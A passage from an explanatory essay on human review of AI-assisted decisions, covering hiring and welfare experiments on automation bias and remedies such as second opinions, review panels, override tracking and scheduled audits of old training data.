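| AI Act, Article 86 | Explanation of a harmful decision | Unclear |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No fully automated significant decisions, with exceptions; human intervention on request | Yes |
| UK 2025 Act | Human intervention for people affected by fully automated significant decisions | Yes |
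| Canada's directive | A person makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Yes |

These rights mostly concern decisions about a particular person. If an AI tool omits the blocked dialysis clinic from its summary of a consultation, the 25 people who mentioned it cannot use these rights to demand that an official read their comments. The rights also don't help someone whose opinion a chatbot never mentions.

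### One rejected applicant

Suppose Nadia applies for a job as a transport planner at a company in the EU. A tool trained on the company's past hiring scores her 38 out of 100, and the company automatically rejects anyone below 50. Nadia spent six years caring for her father, then retrained at a college the company has never hired from. She asks for a human review.

The request goes to Tom, a junior recruiter with 40 reviews to finish in four hours, which gives him six minutes for each. He sees Nadia's application, her score and a note that her "employment continuity" is low. The note is accurate, so he confirms the rejection. Nadia has received human intervention, but Tom's decision still follows the company's old preference for unbroken careers.

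For his review to be worth having, Tom needs:

- **Authority.** He must be able to put Nadia on the shortlist, and overturning a score must not count against him.
- **Time.** He needs long enough to judge the application as if it had no score.
- **Information.** He should know that continuity lowers the score because past recruiters disliked gaps, and that the tool has seen almost nobody with Nadia's background. He also needs Nadia's own account of those six years.
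- **Reasons.** He should have to explain his decision in terms of the job and send the explanation to Nadia. "Score below 50" would not be enough. Written reasons let her contest the decision, and let the company notice if the same bad reason keeps coming up.

The law covers these needs unevenly. The AI Act mentions authority and competence, and the GDPR lets Nadia give her side, but none of the rules above sets a minimum time for a review.

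### When people see biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people correct biased hiring advice. The researchers recruited 575 people online in the United States, asked each to screen candidates for four jobs, and got usable data from 528. Every job had five male candidates. Two were White and two belonged to one other group (Black, Hispanic or Asian), and these four were equally qualified. The fifth was clearly unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants had four minutes to choose three people, so anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to favour one group.

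The first job came without advice, and the rest came with recommendations from a simulated AI that was balanced, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderate bias matched the level the researchers had measured in real language models. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs.

| Simulated advice | AI favoured White candidates | Participants favoured White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
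| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% |
| Recommended only White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Recommended only the other group | 0% | 9% |

Participants showed no racial preference in these jobs when they chose alone, but when the AI's recommendations were moderately biased, they reproduced that bias almost exactly. They resisted severe bias only slightly. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates, even participants who rated its advice as poor shifted strongly towards those candidates.

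The candidates were equally good, so participants gave up nothing by following the advice. The experiment therefore shows that people follow advice when candidates are closely matched, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would pass over a much better candidate to do so. The participants were also not professional recruiters. However, the researchers discarded the 15% of trials in which someone had picked the unqualified candidate, so the remaining choices came from people who were paying at least some attention.

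A participant could hardly have detected the bias from one job. An AI's recommendation of two White candidates for a sales job may be justified, and the pattern becomes visible only across many jobs. Reviewing cases one by one generally has this weakness.

Wilson and colleagues also had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measured how readily they linked racial groups with high or low status. Employers use such tests in bias training. Taking the test seemed to make people up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so this is weak support for using the test as a remedy.

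### Professionals with money at stake

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with people who make such decisions for a living. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany:

1. Members of the public, in the role of applicants, added up numbers against the clock and played a game that showed how much of a loan they would pay back.
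2. The researchers trained models to predict these results. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality, among other things, while a "fair" AI left both out.
3. Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

The professionals followed the advice much less than Wilson and colleagues' participants did. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

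The generic AI still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. The generic AI favoured men strongly and Germans slightly, and professionals who used it discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI removed the bias against men but not the nationality bias.

The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, even though the researchers had told them that relying on the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. If an explicit warning about a particular tool made no difference, the general awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for probably won't achieve much.

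Reviewers who rarely follow an AI can still pass on its bias, because it pushes them all in the same direction. Suppose recruiters choosing between a man and a woman pick the man half the time when they decide alone, and an AI recommends the man 80% of the time. If they follow the AI in 10% of cases and decide alone in the rest, they pick the man in 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 50% = 53% of cases. The recruiters greatly reduce the AI's bias, but they still favor men more than if they had never seen its advice.

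EU Policy Lab (2025), a summary from the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient and "may even perpetuate" discrimination. The first claim is well supported. The second depends on what human oversight is compared with, since professionals who ignored so much of the generic AI's advice probably discriminated less than the AI would have alone.

### Staff who caught wrong scores

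In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American researcher Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. Worse, in his view, the promise of a human check makes it easier for an agency to adopt a tool it should not use, and lets it blame front-line staff when the tool fails. Green would require agencies to show, before adopting a tool, that it is suitable and that people can really oversee it, then submit this evidence for public review and approval.

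Poland's employment offices fit his argument. From 2014 to 2019, they used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change the result, but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases. Critics said this was partly because staff lacked time and feared their supervisors.

Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which calls about suspected abuse or neglect to investigate. At one stage, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova worked out what the scores should have been. They found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval.

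Cheng and colleagues (2022) later examined four years of decisions in the same county. If the tool had decided alone, the share of cases selected for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for White children. The gap under the staff's actual decisions was 9 points. This is evidence that reviewers can reduce a disparity, although a smaller gap doesn't prove that the individual decisions were right, and nobody had designed the tool to decide alone.

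The staff in Allegheny knew what the caller had said, which the score didn't take into account, and they used the tool every day. Wilson and colleagues' participants had only a few minutes and a set of applications written to be equally good. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, also considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. Green is right that a law can't assume oversight works, but the Allegheny case suggests that it can work for experienced people with their own source of information.

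### When the reviewer agrees with the bias

A reviewer with plenty of time and information may still confirm a biased recommendation because she shares the bias. At St George's, the program's scores closely matched the selection panel's. If a rejected applicant had appealed to that panel, its members would probably have agreed with the program and taken their agreement as a sign that it worked.

The same applies to majority opinions. Suppose 70% of people find a certain joke hateful, a filter removes it, and the author appeals to a randomly chosen reviewer. The reviewer has a 70% chance of upholding the removal. Her agreement would add little evidence that the filter was right, because she comes from the same population whose opinions the filter learned.

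Reviewers also apply their employers' norms. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, who saw themselves as representing the company and put its interests above their own view of fairness. They asked for better guidance on when to override an AI. But if a company tells reviewers that career gaps are a bad sign, the reviewers who follow its guidance most carefully will reject Nadia most consistently.

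A reviewer also cannot easily draw on experience with unusual applicants. A firm that has never hired from Nadia's college has not seen how its graduates perform on the job, so Tom's guess about her is based on as little evidence as the tool's.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Reviewers could record their own decision before seeing the AI's recommendation, an approach researchers have tested several times. In an experiment with 199 people, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared ordinary AI advice and explanations with designs that forced people to think, including one that made them answer before seeing the advice. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less.

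Asking reviewers for a provisional answer before they see the AI's can also make them stubborn. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who gave a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right.

Whether committing to a choice before seeing the AI's advice reduces bias depends on how people choose without it. In the well-paid jobs that Wilson and colleagues tested, unaided choices were balanced, so committing to them would probably have kept out much of the AI's bias. The professionals in Italy and Germany already had preferences about gender and nationality, which this method would leave in place. It also removes most of the time savings for which the employer bought the tool. A less time-consuming version would have reviewers decide a random 5% of cases without advice and compare the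 results with the rest.

### Showing a dissenting recommendation

A second opinion gives the reviewer a reason to hesitate before accepting the AI's recommendation. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested second opinions in three randomised experiments. When people always saw one beside the AI's recommendation, they relied less on the AI both when it was wrong and when it was right. Letting them ask for a colleague's opinion when they wanted it avoided the drop in reliance on correct recommendations in some cases.

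A second AI may simply repeat the first one's mistake, since different language models often give the same wrong answer. The second opinion should therefore come from a source with a reason to differ, such as a model trained only on recent decisions, or a prediction of how the people the content is about would judge it, as in jury learning. For Nadia, it might read: "A model that ignores career gaps gives this applicant 61." No published trials seem to have tested second opinions chosen to represent a minority view or a newer norm.

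### Panels of different reviewers

A mixed panel is more likely than one reviewer to include someone who sees the problem, but the voting rule affects whether that person's objection changes the outcome. Suppose 20% of potential reviewers would object to a recommendation, and a company picks reviewers at random.

| Review procedure | Chance that the objection succeeds |
|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% |
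| Three reviewers, majority decides | 10% |
| Three reviewers, any one can demand a fuller review | 49% |

With majority voting, the panel needs at least two objectors, and the probability of having them is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%. Compared with using a single reviewer, this triples the company's costs and roughly halves the minority's chances. If one objection is enough, the chance is 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8%. This rule also leads to more reviews of sound recommendations, so it suits decisions where a missed objection does more harm than a delay.

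The best evidence on mixed panels comes from courts. Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) found that male judges on American appeals courts were more likely to side with the person alleging sex discrimination when a woman sat on the panel. A lone member can therefore influence the others, even without a veto. It is an open question whether this also happens when a panel reviews an AI's recommendation, and an AI that backs the majority might make a lone member easier to ignore.

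### Tracking overrides

An employer can record how often reviewers overrule the AI, for whom and why. The studies in Allegheny were possible because the county had kept both the scores and the decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues want organisations to review overrides too, because reviewers can use them to favour people they like. If reviewers overturn the AI's rejection for 8% of rejected men and 2% of rejected women, their interventions are adding bias.

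An override rate means little without the AI's error rate. If reviewers overturn 2% of rejections, the AI may be excellent, or the reviewers may be accepting nearly all its decisions without checking them. If the AI wrongly rejects 10% of applicants, a 2% override rate leaves at least four-fifths of those mistakes uncorrected. Employers could measure how many errors reviewers catch by planting test cases with known errors, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans to test screeners. If a reviewer catches 10 of 50 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 20%, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

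Setting a target for overrides would make the override rate an unreliable measure. Reviewers who must overturn 5% of cases will do so whether or not that many decisions are wrong, and may well choose the cases that need the least explanation.

### Fixed dates for re-examining old data

These repairs do little if every reviewer shares the old norm, because then nobody objects or complains. Organisations can schedule compulsory checks that take place even without a complaint. St George's program did all the initial selection from 1982, but two lecturers did not report it until December 1986. With a compulsory check every two years, the first would have been in 1984, though it would have helped only if someone outside the selection panel had done it.

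On that date, the organisation could compare the years its records cover with changes in the law, in the job and in its own policies. It could then retrain the model without the oldest records and see whose scores change most. If the scores of people with career gaps rise sharply, somebody has to decide whether the organisation still wants to penalise gaps. Recent records may include only a few members of small groups, so more evidence is needed about them. Interviewing a random sample of rejected applicants would provide it, and would also reveal decisions that everyone involved had wrongly considered correct.

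Some existing rules come close to this. New York City's bias audits recur every year, but they do not check whether the training records are out of date. Canada's directive requires departments to update their impact assessments on a schedule. No trial seems to have compared organisations with and without a fixed date for re-examining old data, so the case for setting such a date rests on examples such as St George's.
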